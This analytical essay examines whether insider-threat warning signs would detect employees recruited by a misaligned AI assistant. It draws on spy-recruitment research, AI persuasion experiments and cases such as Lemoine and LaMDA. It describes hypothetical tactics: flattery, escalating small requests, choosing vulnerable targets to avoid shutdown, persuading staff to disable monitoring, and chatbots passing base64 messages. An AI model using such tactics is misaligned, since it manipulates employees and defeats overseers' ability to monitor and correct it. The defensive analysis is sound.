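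Burkett's evidence is weaker than his confidence suggests. Cialdini's research mostly concerns everyday requests, which are much smaller than a request to commit treason. In one of his stories, he buys two chocolate bars from a Boy Scout who had first offered him circus tickets. Burkett also applies Cialdini's principles to famous spy cases in hindsight, and he does not compare how often officers succeed with and without them.

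### Replacing Viktor with an assistant

Now suppose Viktor does not exist. Nadia's employer gives her an AI assistant that runs simulations and drafts her reports. The assistant is misaligned, and its goal is to get her to copy restricted files to an outside server.

The assistant does not have to search for Nadia, because she opens it every morning. It can see what she works on, and perhaps which systems she can use. It does not need months of lunches either, because its help throughout the day gives it some of the advantages of reciprocation, and its broad knowledge gives it some of those of authority. If it stores past conversations, it can remind her of what she once said she believed. It may also flatter her and agree with her, a tendency researchers call sycophancy, which would help get her to like it. The assistant is probably weakest on social proof. Burkett considers the officer's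 presence, with an organisation behind it, the strongest form of social proof, while an assistant can only tell Nadia that other people agree with it.

When the recruiter is an AI, there are no embassy visits, trips, presents or foreign friend to notice. Nadia has no contact to report, because the contact is with a tool her employer told her to use. Viktor would have had to start hiding the relationship at some stage, but the assistant can handle her in the same chat window where it recruited her. However, a work assistant may leave a written record of every conversation, which Viktor's lunches did not.

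Some warning signs return if the AI pays or blackmails an employee, or sends another person to meet her. If it pays Nadia, she has money she cannot explain. *The Digital Case Officer*, a 2025 paper from SCSP, an American think tank on technology and national security, predicts that AI-run operations will tailor payments in digital currency. The record of the payment would then be in a different place, but Nadia would still have to spend the money to benefit from it. If the AI blackmailed an employee, she might look frightened or decide to report it. Burkett warns that coerced sources are often angry and resentful and do only enough to avoid punishment, which is why CIA training discourages coercion. Meetings could also return if the AI needed another person to collect something from her.

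Some warning signs don't depend on a human recruiter. Nadia still has to copy the files, and monitoring software can record this whoever asked her. But the act may not resemble espionage. The directive's 12 signs of the act mostly concern people obtaining or mishandling classified or sensitive information, whereas an AI might want someone to widen its permissions or switch off a monitor. An AI with its own access to company systems could do most of the work itself and need only a human's approval, which would match nothing on the Defense Department's list if that person had the authority to give it.

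SCSP seriously doubts that an AI could get this far. Its paper, based on workshops with intelligence and industry experts, proposes that American agencies use AI at every step of the cycle, including to hold hundreds of long conversations at once. But it would leave the deepest part of the work to people, arguing that an algorithm cannot build the trust needed to persuade someone to betray their country. It quotes Richard Moore, then head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, who called the bond between a source and an officer "uniquely stubbornly human."

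The same paper also predicts that people may come to see the AI as an unusually understanding friend. The two claims are hard to reconcile, and SCSP bases both on expert judgement rather than a trial. Part of its worry is that its digital officer pretends to be human. A source who found out that they had risked their life for a machine might feel betrayed and stop cooperating. Nadia has always known that her assistant is an AI, so it does not face that danger, but this does not show that she would risk her career for it.

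### A prediction for each kind of insider

The table applies this reasoning to the covert accomplice, the open advocate and the unwitting helper. Its predictions are inferred from what causes each sign, because there are no known cases to check them against. "Ordinary rate" means the rate among loyal employees in similar jobs.

| Cause and typical signs | Covert accomplice | Open advocate | Unwitting helper |
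|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier circumstances: debt, divorce, grievance | Ordinary rate or higher, depending on whom an AI can win over | Ordinary rate or higher, for the same reason | Ordinary rate |
| Contact with a recruiter: foreign friends, meetings, trips, gifts | Ordinary rate | Ordinary rate | Ordinary rate |
| Payment or threats: sudden wealth, visible fear | Only if the AI also pays or threatens | Unlikely | Unlikely |
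| The act: copying, unusual access, disabled controls | Likely, unless it falls within normal duties | Unlikely while she is still asking for permission | Likely, unless it falls within normal duties |
| Concealment: false explanations, altered records | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely, unless the AI gives him a false reason to keep quiet |

The second row is the most certain, because without a human recruiter there is nobody to meet. The last row assumes that keeping a secret produces visible signs, and that assumption depends on research into the burden of secrecy. The first row is the hardest to fill in, and the most important for programs that rely on signs of vulnerability.

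### Does an AI need people in crisis?

Personal troubles may be common among known spies partly because recruiters look for people who have them. A human officer has time for only a few targets, so he picks people who look likely to agree, often people in trouble. An AI that already talks to the whole workforce could try everyone, so personal trouble might be a weaker warning sign.

Wilder, a CIA psychologist, gives some support to the first half of the argument. She describes recruiters who find a vulnerable person and make that person's crisis worse, which she calls "ripening" the target. A recruiter may therefore be partly responsible for a divorce that turns bitter during a recruitment.

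But about 60 per cent of the spies in Herbig's latest group volunteered, so no officer had picked them out for their troubles. Wilder names three conditions for espionage: a dysfunctional personality, an acute crisis, and an easy opportunity, which includes someone willing to receive the secrets. In an interview broadcast by the radio station WMOT (2017), she gave divorce and bankruptcy as examples of crises. In her account, a crisis narrows a person's attention until spying looks like a way out. If she is right, crisis matters because it affects the person's judgement, and it would still matter if the listener were an AI.

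But Wilder limits her analysis to spies who acted mainly out of self-interest. She acknowledges that a few people spy because they feel a moral duty to, and she did not intend her three conditions to explain them. An employee who comes to believe that an AI deserves its freedom would be closer to that group.

People in distress may also be the easiest for an AI to reach. When nobody else is awake, they may confide in it about troubles that their employer cannot see. Wilder stresses that a crisis can be entirely private. The CIA officer Jim Nicholson was advancing well and living a comfortable middle-class life, but he felt humiliated that he had no savings and could not give his children more. He volunteered to spy for Russia. Monitoring for bankruptcy or a failing career would have revealed little, but he could have told a chatbot how he felt. Wilder also describes dependent people, who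 seem well adjusted while a relationship they rely on lasts and will do almost anything to preserve it.

Both sides of this argument can be partly right, as some invented figures show. Suppose 10,000 employees use the same AI and 1,000 of them are in a visible crisis. The AI wins over five of those 1,000 and nine of the other 9,000, so a person in crisis is five times as likely to be won over. Yet nine of the 14 insiders were not in crisis, because most employees are not. The sign's hit rate is 36 per cent (5 of 14) and its false-alarm rate is about 10 per cent, so an insider is between three and four times as likely to show it as a loyal colleague.

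If a human officer approached only people in crisis, every insider he recruited would show that warning sign. If an AI approached everyone, the sign would be weaker, but it would still be useful unless people in crisis were no easier to persuade than anyone else. Nobody has measured whether they are easier to persuade to commit an act as serious as betraying an employer.

A misaligned AI could talk to everyone with little effort, but if it understood the risks, it would have reason to be selective about whom it tried to recruit. Each attempt gives someone a chance to report it, and one report might lead the company to retrain the model or shut it down. American officers in the Second World War were also told to be careful, sounding people out with half-suggestions and leaving themselves a way out if the answer was no.

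An AI choosing employees to recruit might well pick troubled ones. SCSP's paper opens with an imagined day in 2028, written by a language model, in which an AI singles out a foreign researcher because of his travel, his anonymous posts about research ethics, and signs of social withdrawal and professional frustration. The paper also warns that an AI without ethical limits might calculate that exploiting a personal tragedy was the most efficient way to recruit someone. A foreign service that used AI this way would target many of the same people that insider threat programs already watch, so the classic signs would keep much of their value.

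### Doubts about AI as an opening

An AI looking for receptive people might have more success with those who work on AI than with people who are in debt or divorced. Mulligan (2026) argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that many people who work on AI are conflicted about it, because they are unsure how it will develop, how dangerous it may become, and what it will do to work and human relationships. Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, regards this as an unusual motive that American officers should understand when they recruit foreign AI specialists. Some specialists will respond to the idea that the West must win the race with China. Others think that rivalry is trivial compared with the risk to humanity's survival, and they will want to hear that only the United States can develop AI carefully.

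Mulligan writes about human officers, not AI recruiters, but the motive he describes does not require debt, a foreign tie or anger at a manager. It belongs under ideology in the MICE scheme. However, the official lists include sympathy with foreign powers and violent causes, but not unease about one's own work.

A recruiter can use a person's fear of AI by claiming that one side will be more careful than the others, as in the pitch Mulligan suggests. An AI could make the same kind of claim about itself, for instance that its makers are cutting corners and that it would behave more responsibly if they restricted it less. Someone with this fear might still be harder for an AI to win over, since they already expect an AI to manipulate people. Persuading someone who worries that companies mistreat their models would take a different argument, closer to the appeals to AI welfare that Dassanayake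 and colleagues describe.

Mulligan gives no figures for how common these doubts are or how often they have led anyone to spy. If they are as widespread as he suggests, they would be a poor indicator. Suppose 40 per cent of a laboratory's loyal staff have serious doubts about their work. Even if every persuaded insider shared those doubts, an insider would be only two and a half times as likely to show the sign as a loyal colleague, and about 400 people in a staff of a thousand would show it. Many of them would be the employees who take the dangers most seriously, and monitoring them for doubts would give them a reason to stop raising concerns openly.

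## Can an AI win over someone with no crisis or grievance?

Experiments suggest that AI can persuade people who have no crisis or grievance. Programs that watch for debt, divorce and resentment might miss such recruits. In a single open conversation, AI models have changed ordinary volunteers' political opinions and persuaded them to sign petitions and give away small sums. Quiet persuasion over several weeks had much less effect, and none of the experiments asked anyone to take a serious risk.

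### One conversation about politics

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 volunteers from an online survey panel typed messages to an AI or human persuader, or had a neutral chat with an AI as a comparison. The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. In three of the experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on British policy, and the volunteers rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the volunteers whether their partner was a person or an AI.

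The AI models raised agreement by about 14 points more than the neutral chat did. The debaters, who had chosen the positions themselves, raised it by about 8 points, and by just under 10 after practising against the AI that had beaten them. Among volunteers who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

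People in crisis cannot alone account for an effect this large. If one in ten volunteers was in crisis and the AI persuaded only them, each would have had to move by about 140 points on a 100-point scale to produce the average. Even if a quarter were in crisis, each would have had to move by 56 points. The AI must therefore have changed the minds of many people without serious troubles, although people in trouble may still have moved further.

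The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and the volunteers were poor at telling them apart. An engineer discussing her own speciality would probably catch more errors, but she would have a harder time with claims nobody can check, such as what an AI feels.

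When the researchers contacted volunteers again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An employee convinced by one conversation would probably lose most of that conviction too, unless something renewed it. A work assistant could renew it every day, but nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations of this kind make the effect last.

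The fourth experiment measured donations as well as opinions. Volunteers talked to Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the volunteers another £1, and the earlier conversations with the AI or the canvassers had no detectable effect on how much the volunteers gave.

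### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Those volunteers had agreed to a conversation, and it was entirely about the subject in dispute. In slow conversion, an assistant would instead make occasional remarks over months, without the employee ever noticing that it was arguing for anything. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something close to this.

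Researchers built a chatbot platform and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Those who already used AI could bring a summary of their preferences, written by their usual model. Everyone used an ordinary assistant for four weeks, and then 3,160 people were divided into three groups for the next eight. In the first group, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could arise naturally. The second and third groups kept the ordinary assistant, but at the end each person in the third group also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

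Eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread). The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues calculated that in a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the quiet argument by about 1, which is too small to distinguish from no effect.

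One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. But people who did see the arguments still changed their views little. Participants whose habits gave the assistant more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those who gave it the fewest, yet their views changed no more. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up.

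On a five-point scale, the participants rated the assistant 0.13 points higher than the control group did for trying to persuade them, and 0.12 points higher for bias. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences are small, and during the experiment the participants trusted and used the assistant about as much as the control group did. Some may have sensed a slant but not thought it worth complaining about.

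Hiding its intent may make an AI less persuasive. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a book with help from a chatbot that promoted certain titles. They picked a promoted book 55.5 per cent of the time when the researchers had told them about the promotion and labelled the books "Sponsored". When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal what it was doing, the figure fell to 40.7 per cent.

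These results count against the idea that an assistant could convert people through hints they never notice. An AI that argued its case openly would be more likely to succeed, and the employee would know it had tried to persuade them. But colleagues can't see a private chat, so an open argument would give them no more warning than a hidden one unless somebody read the conversation.

### When the subject comes up every day

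Few people discuss basic income with a chatbot, but an AI safety researcher may spend much of the day talking with an AI about AI models and how they are restricted and monitored. The openings that Velez and colleagues had to create would arise on their own in those conversations.

A smaller test on the same platform suggests how much this could matter. In the third week, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had instructions to present social media favourably to some of them and gave the rest a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight weeks on basic income, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. The comparison is rough because the subjects differ, but a slanted assistant clearly had more influence when people discussed the subject it was slanted on.

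Time and familiarity might also make a difference. Participants had used the assistant for only four weeks before the quiet argument began, whereas an employee might rely on the same one for years. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss personal relationships with a chatbot once a day for five days. Some of the chatbots had a memory of earlier conversations or a profile of the user, and others had neither. Participants' sense of closeness to the AI depended more on repeated contact than on whether the chatbot had this information. If that holds over longer periods, an assistant without a memory could also become a trusted companion. But the study lasted only five days, and people can feel close to an AI without being persuaded by it.

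Velez and colleagues also instructed their assistant to be restrained, limiting it to one mention per conversation. A misaligned AI could choose its own moments and change an approach that wasn't working, and a stronger model might do this well. The researchers argue that pushing harder would also be easier to detect, which seems right for a company that steers millions of users in the same direction. But an AI that focused on three or four employees would leave far fewer conversations to compare.

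### Goals the employee already has

An AI may be able to win over an employee without changing what they care about, by asking for something that appears to serve a goal they already have, such as making AI safer or completing a military mission.

The best evidence on this question comes from petitions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average and raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

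The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but they increased signing mainly among people who already supported it. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to the difference in politics between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters. They also found no correlation between how far a version of the AI changed opinions and how many signatures it won, but they tested only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate link. In a more direct comparison in the second experiment, the strategy of giving people plenty of information about the issue was the best at changing opinions and the worst at winning signatures.

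In a scenario from Dassanayake and colleagues, an AI asks safety researchers for wider access to speed up their work. A researcher who is happy in her job can agree without adopting a new cause, because the request appeals to the cause that drew her to the job. Her commitment, which a manager would rightly see as a good sign, makes the request more attractive. The classic warning signs would help little here, since they are meant to identify employees who have turned against the organisation or might do so.

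The petition experiments support only part of this story. People who signed a petition about animal welfare could read what they were signing, but the researcher would have to trust the assistant's claim that the access served safety. She might also be the person most likely to ask why the access was necessary for the work.

### Small requests that grow

Human recruiters often begin with a harmless request, as in Burkett's example of the internal telephone directory. In *Compliance without Pressure*, Freedman and Fraser (1966) reported the classic experiments on what they called the foot-in-the-door technique. People who had agreed to a small request were more likely to agree to a larger one later. In the second experiment, this worked even when a different person made the larger request. An AI might therefore benefit from a small favour that an employee had already done for somebody else.

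Later research supports the foot-in-the-door effect for requests to help others. *Influences of past moral behavior* (Ferguson, 2024) combined 217 results, from more than 31,000 people, on how a good deed affects what a person does next. In foot-in-the-door studies with such requests, the first favour increased later helpfulness by 0.44 standard deviations. A typical person who had done the first favour would be more helpful than about 67 per cent of those who had not. But in studies that measured bad behaviour, people who had just done something good were somewhat more likely to misbehave (0.25 standard deviations), as if the good deed had given them permission.

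Both tendencies could help an AI. A conscientious engineer who had done several favours for a project might agree to another, and might also forgive herself for skipping a security check. But a favour in an experiment is much less serious than a major security breach, and an experiment that makes a single larger request does not test whether people would keep agreeing through a dozen steps. The engineer could stop at any point, and a long series of requests would give her, and anyone who saw the results, more chances to wonder what the requests were for.

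The petition experiments tested a version of this technique, called commitment escalation, in which the AI asked in stages. It raised the signing rate by 20.6 percentage points, compared with 16.2 for the information strategy and 23.7 for an AI that could mix all the techniques. Most other approaches worked nearly as well as commitment escalation.

Small steps might also change what a person believes. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their beliefs, and they sometimes adjust the beliefs to fit. An engineer who had already bent several rules for an AI might decide that the rules were wrong. The evidence for this is less secure than it once seemed, because researchers repeated one of the major experimental designs behind the theory and did not get the expected result. Sleegers (2024) cautions in *When replication fails*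 that this does not disprove the theory, since no single design could. Still, a person who has helped an AI may not come to believe in its cause.

### Flattery

Sycophancy could work on contented people, since most people like to hear that they are right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from GPT-4o's generation. The models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, even when users described deception or illegal acts.

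In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their past with an AI. Half received replies that took their side, and the other half received replies that disapproved of what they had done. The first group rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

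The comparison was with a disapproving model, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues included a neutral model in a three-week experiment with 1,364 people (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026). Users of the sycophantic model were not detectably more certain of their views than users of the neutral one. However, the sycophantic model's users became nearly as willing to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family. They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70.

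These users did not spend less time with other people. An employee could therefore come to rely on a flattering assistant for advice without withdrawing from people in a way that colleagues might notice. She might also be less inclined to discuss a dilemma with a friend, who could have told her the assistant's request sounded odd.

Other experiments disagree about how flattery affects judgement. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, based on three experiments with 3,285 people, reports that agreeable chatbots made people overconfident and their political attitudes more extreme. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a puzzle in which people had to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers, which was that the numbers were even. People who saw random examples discovered the rule nearly five times as often as people who used an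 ordinary GPT model, because the model tended to offer examples that fitted the guess people already had.

The website Human Progress quotes a study of 1,500 people who received AI advice on 30 kinds of decision. The advice was flattering and favoured their first inclination, but on average it still moved them away from that inclination. Perhaps even flattering advice includes considerations that people had not thought of.

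Flattery therefore seems better at strengthening a view than creating one. On its own, it is unlikely to win a contented engineer over to a new cause. It could matter more for someone who already half believes that companies mistreat their models and rarely hears anyone agree.

### Who is easier to persuade?

Heavy use of AI and trust in it are the most obvious candidates. In the experiment on basic income, quiet argument had a larger effect on the heaviest users of the platform and on people who trusted it beforehand (0.060 standard deviations, versus 0.021 for those who did not). The difference for trust could easily be due to chance, as could most of the differences between groups. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports that frequent users trusted an AI more, but that a warmer tone and answers tailored to the person's situation made no clear difference.

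Cheng and colleagues found that flattery worked across ages, personalities and levels of experience with AI, and concluded that almost anyone can be susceptible. The effect was stronger on people who saw the adviser as objective and, in one experiment, on people with a favourable attitude to AI.

Loneliness is a plausible risk factor with less direct evidence. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users twice and linked sustained companionship with chatbots to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being later. This fits the idea that some heavy users withdraw, unlike the participants in the three-week experiment, but it does not show that lonely people are easier to persuade. Heavy users may also differ from other users in ways that explain both their chatbot use and their lower well-being.

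If heavy AI use and trust in AI turn out to matter, they will be hard to use as warning signs. At an AI company, most employees probably use AI for much of the day, and many trust it because building it is their job.

### From an opinion to a crime

An employee who changes her mind about AI has not yet done anything wrong. To become a covert accomplice, she would have to knowingly break rules, risk her career and perhaps prison, and hide what she had done from her coworkers. By comparison, the donors in the experiment could lose at most £1, and signing a petition took an email address and a few minutes.

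Talking to an AI does not always change what people do, even when the change would cost them little. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which 572 people entered a real lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of conversation changed how much people decided to give. The chatbot's role was to advise rather than to campaign for the charity, which may explain the result better than the amount of money does.

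An AI might also need to change an accomplice's sense of right and wrong. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate misdeeds, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. A chatbot then tried to make their judgements harsher or milder without telling them. Shifts in both directions lasted at least two weeks, and participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one that did not discuss morals. Their views on how severely to punish the misdeeds changed less consistently.

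The small sample is one reason to be careful with this result. Another is that the chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people rate something a second time. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. Even if they are right, judging nepotism a little less harshly is very different from practising it.

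Averages can also understate the danger, because an AI that needs one accomplice does not need to persuade the average employee. Suppose one person in 5,000 would commit a serious breach after enough conversation with a persuasive AI. An experiment on 1,000 people would probably include no such person, but an organisation with 10,000 staff would employ about two. Chatbots have drawn some people into a cause much further than any of these averages would suggest, although those people may not have been contented beforehand.

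These experiments do not refute Shaw and Sellers's claim that well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts, because no participant did anything hostile. Better experiments are unlikely to settle the matter, since researchers could hardly ask volunteers to commit a real crime. But the experiments do undermine the assumption that a person must be unhappy before an AI can change their mind.

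### When no crime is needed

The open advocate and the unwitting helper can be useful to an AI without making that leap. The administrator who writes a memo against monitoring an AI is doing something much closer to signing a petition than to stealing files. The petition experiments suggest that if she already felt some sympathy for the AI, a few minutes of conversation might be enough to make her speak up. Her reputation might suffer if colleagues found the memo foolish, a risk the petition signers did not have to consider.

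The administrator who switches off the monitoring because the AI has told him it is corrupting an experiment has even less to overcome. He only has to believe a false statement about his own work and make a change that may take a minute. It matters little that persuasion fades over several months, because he needs to believe the statement only for an afternoon. A covert accomplice who had to prepare for weeks would need to stay convinced the whole time.

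In an organisation, though, other people usually have a say. The volunteers in these experiments decided for themselves whether to donate or sign, without needing a manager's or anyone else's approval. The advocate's memo goes to people who have heard the case for monitoring and may disagree with her. The helper may mention the AI's request at lunch, and a colleague who knows the system may tell him that the monitoring has never corrupted anything.

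## What signs did people show when chatbots drew them into a cause?

Outside experiments, some people have gone much further for a chatbot than signing a petition. An engineer tried to get a lawyer for one, Reddit users spread manifestos that chatbots had written, and a man went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow after a chatbot had reassured him about his plan. None of these cases shows a misaligned AI carrying out a plan to recruit anyone, but they do show which signs other people could see and when.

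Most of these people were easy to notice, usually because they talked about the chatbot. Some also showed classic warning signs such as isolation or a grievance, though sometimes only after the chatbot had influenced them.

### The engineer who told everyone

Blake Lemoine is the closest case to an actual insider. He had worked at Google for about seven years and belonged to its Responsible AI organisation. In autumn 2021, he began testing LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot system, for discriminatory and hateful language. *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022) describes how his conversations with LaMDA about religion turned to its rights and personhood.

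In one exchange, Lemoine and LaMDA discussed Isaac Asimov's fictional law that robots must protect themselves unless this conflicts with human orders or safety. Lemoine thought the law made robots slaves. LaMDA asked whether a butler was a slave, and he answered that butlers get paid. LaMDA replied that it did not need money because it was an AI. Lemoine said this apparent awareness of its own needs was what "led me down the rabbit hole."

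In April 2022, he sent senior executives a document called "Is LaMDA Sentient?", with extracts from the conversations. According to a New York Times report carried by the Deccan Herald, he told them that LaMDA was like a child of seven or eight and wanted Google to ask for its consent before experimenting on it. A vice president and the head of responsible innovation looked into his claims and dismissed them.

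Lemoine and Google gave different accounts of how the company treated him. In a blog post quoted by Dazed, Lemoine wrote that people there "literally laughed in my face." In a statement in The National (2022), Google described an extensive review and many months of discussion. Lemoine also said that human resources staff had asked whether he had seen a psychiatrist recently, and the company suggested that he take mental health leave.

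He then looked for help outside the company. He invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA, spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google, and invited Tiku to try the chatbot. He also gave a US senator's office documents that he said showed religious discrimination. The next day, 6 June, Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. Before he lost access to his account, he emailed about 200 colleagues under the subject "LaMDA is sentient" and asked them to take care of it, but nobody replied.

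On 11 June, the day Tiku's article appeared, Lemoine published a long interview with LaMDA. In a tweet reproduced by SFist (2022), he wrote that Google might call this sharing proprietary property, but he called it sharing "a discussion that I had with one of my coworkers." CNN (2022) reported that Google fired him in July for violating its employment and data security policies. When Futurism interviewed him later, he still believed that some AI systems were sentient.

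Lemoine is an example of the open advocate. Google's executives had his belief in writing weeks before he went to the press, so the company did not need to detect it. But he also broke confidentiality rules, which shows that an insider who never hides a belief can still leak information because of it.

By June, he also showed some of the classic signs, including a long quarrel with managers and a complaint against human resources. The quarrel was about LaMDA, so the grievance seems to have followed his change of mind. The critical pathway puts strain and resentment first, but his resentment may have grown because his employer rejected what he had come to believe. A program that looks for grievances might have noticed him eventually, but his memo was an earlier and much clearer sign.

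Lemoine may have been unusually receptive. Tiku mentions that he was a mystic Christian priest who had studied the occult, and suggests that he "may have been predestined to believe in LaMDA." But Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's work on ethical AI, had introduced him to new colleagues as "Google's conscience." His receptiveness is easier to see in hindsight, since before 2022 his seriousness about moral questions could have looked like a reason to trust him with this work.

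LaMDA does not appear to have been recruiting anyone. When Tiku asked if it thought of itself as a person, it answered no. Lemoine told her this was because she had never treated it like one, and her second conversation went more smoothly after he advised her on phrasing. In his published interview, part of which e-flux (2022) reproduced, he similarly told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and it agreed. Google says hundreds of its researchers and engineers talked to LaMDA and reached a different conclusion from his. But LaMDA was far weaker than current models, so this is weak evidence of how many people a current one could convince.

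### Users who worked for their chatbots

In 2025, many people with no connection to an AI company took up causes like Lemoine's. In the online essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) investigated what chatbots were doing with users who had become psychotic. Lopez searched by hand through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and found a wider pattern in which users promoted the interests of a chatbot's "persona", the character it had taken on in their conversations. Lopez thinks most of these users were not psychotic. The great majority of cases began with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that many people were using at the time.

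The essay describes a typical course through 2025, although the timing and order varied:

- **April:** A user, sometimes with a long-dormant account, becomes interested in AI and later reports having "awakened" a chatbot.
- **May:** The user introduces the persona on several forums. Their earlier interests fade from the account, and the chatbot writes most of their comments.
- **June:** The two begin a project, such as a website, a manifesto, a campaign for AI rights, or prompts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots.
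- **July:** Some accounts post almost nothing except AI-written text, and personas hold long conversations with each other.
- **August:** Many users start to return to their old interests after OpenAI retires GPT-4o. Others campaign successfully to bring it back.

Anyone who read the account could easily see these changes. Posts became more frequent and filled with spirals, alchemical symbols and phrases about awakening. An employer would have had more difficulty seeing them, since it would first need to know which account belonged to which employee.

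Many users also seem to have felt specially chosen. Personas gave them titles such as "Flamebearer", and Lopez believes that altruism, curiosity and an inflated sense of importance that the chatbot encouraged all motivated them. Human recruiters also appeal to ego. But the people who shared manifestos were often modest about them and admitted knowing little about the subject.

Lopez lists heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness, neurodivergence, brain injury and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors. Lopez formed these impressions from public posts and had no comparison group. People who write openly about a chatbot they believe has awakened may also be more willing to write about drugs or a diagnosis. Lopez also found successful software developers and people who used to mock AI enthusiasts among the posters.

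Some users may have helped unwittingly. In one conversation between two personas, the chatbots switched to base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and numbers. Lopez presumes that the users who passed the messages along no longer knew what they contained. The decoded messages mentioned non-violence and the preservation of life.

In a comment under Lopez's essay, a reader objected that it analysed the chatbots' texts but barely covered what the users believed. The reader compared this to describing Christianity as a strange text that infects people, without mentioning that Christians think it is true. If a user believes that a chatbot is a suffering being, posting odd messages on its behalf is easy to understand, and the reader thought misguided altruism described this better than parasitism. Lopez replied that a user's good motives do not make the relationship harmless.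 Lopez had avoided discussing individual delusions partly to protect the people involved.

If the objection is right and the users acted mainly from sincere concern, the mystical language was a feature of these particular chatbots, and insider threat programs could not rely on it to identify other recruits. An employee persuaded by a more sober argument about AI welfare might write in ordinary professional language.

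Lopez considered whether the personas were deliberately, if naïvely, trying to take power, but thought it more likely that most of the harmful behaviour had emerged without malice. Lopez could not settle the question from public posts, which seldom include the private conversations that led to them.

### A plan older than the chatbot

Jaswant Singh Chail hid his plan to kill the Queen from his family but discussed it with a chatbot. On Christmas Day 2021, when he was 19, police arrested him in the private grounds of Windsor Castle, where he was carrying a loaded crossbow. He told them he was there to kill the Queen. The judge set out the evidence and his conclusions in enough detail to separate the chatbot's role from what came before it (Hilliard (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*).

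Chail conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which British troops killed many Indians. That March he applied unsuccessfully to the Ministry of Defence Police, partly to get closer to the royal family. He searched online for the royal family's Christmas arrangements in September and bought the crossbow on 9 November. He did not join Replika, an app for creating AI companions, until 2 December.

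His illness probably began before then too. Hilliard found that Chail was psychotic by the time of the offence. He could not say when the psychosis began, but thought September was the earliest likely time. He also found that the idea of killing the Queen came before the psychosis and was not a product of it.

Chail exchanged more than 5,000 messages with his Replika companion, which he called Sarai, and chatted with it almost every night between 8 and 22 December, according to RNZ (2023). He told Sarai on 5 December that he was an assassin, and on 17 December that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. When he asked whether he could act earlier than planned, the chatbot reassured him that this would be all right.

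But the chatbot had also told him that his purpose was to live. Chail later told police that he remembered those words at the castle and gave himself up because of them, and Hilliard accepted that this was why he had abandoned the plan. The chatbot's messages encouraged him at some points and helped stop him at the end, which suggests that it was not following a consistent plan.

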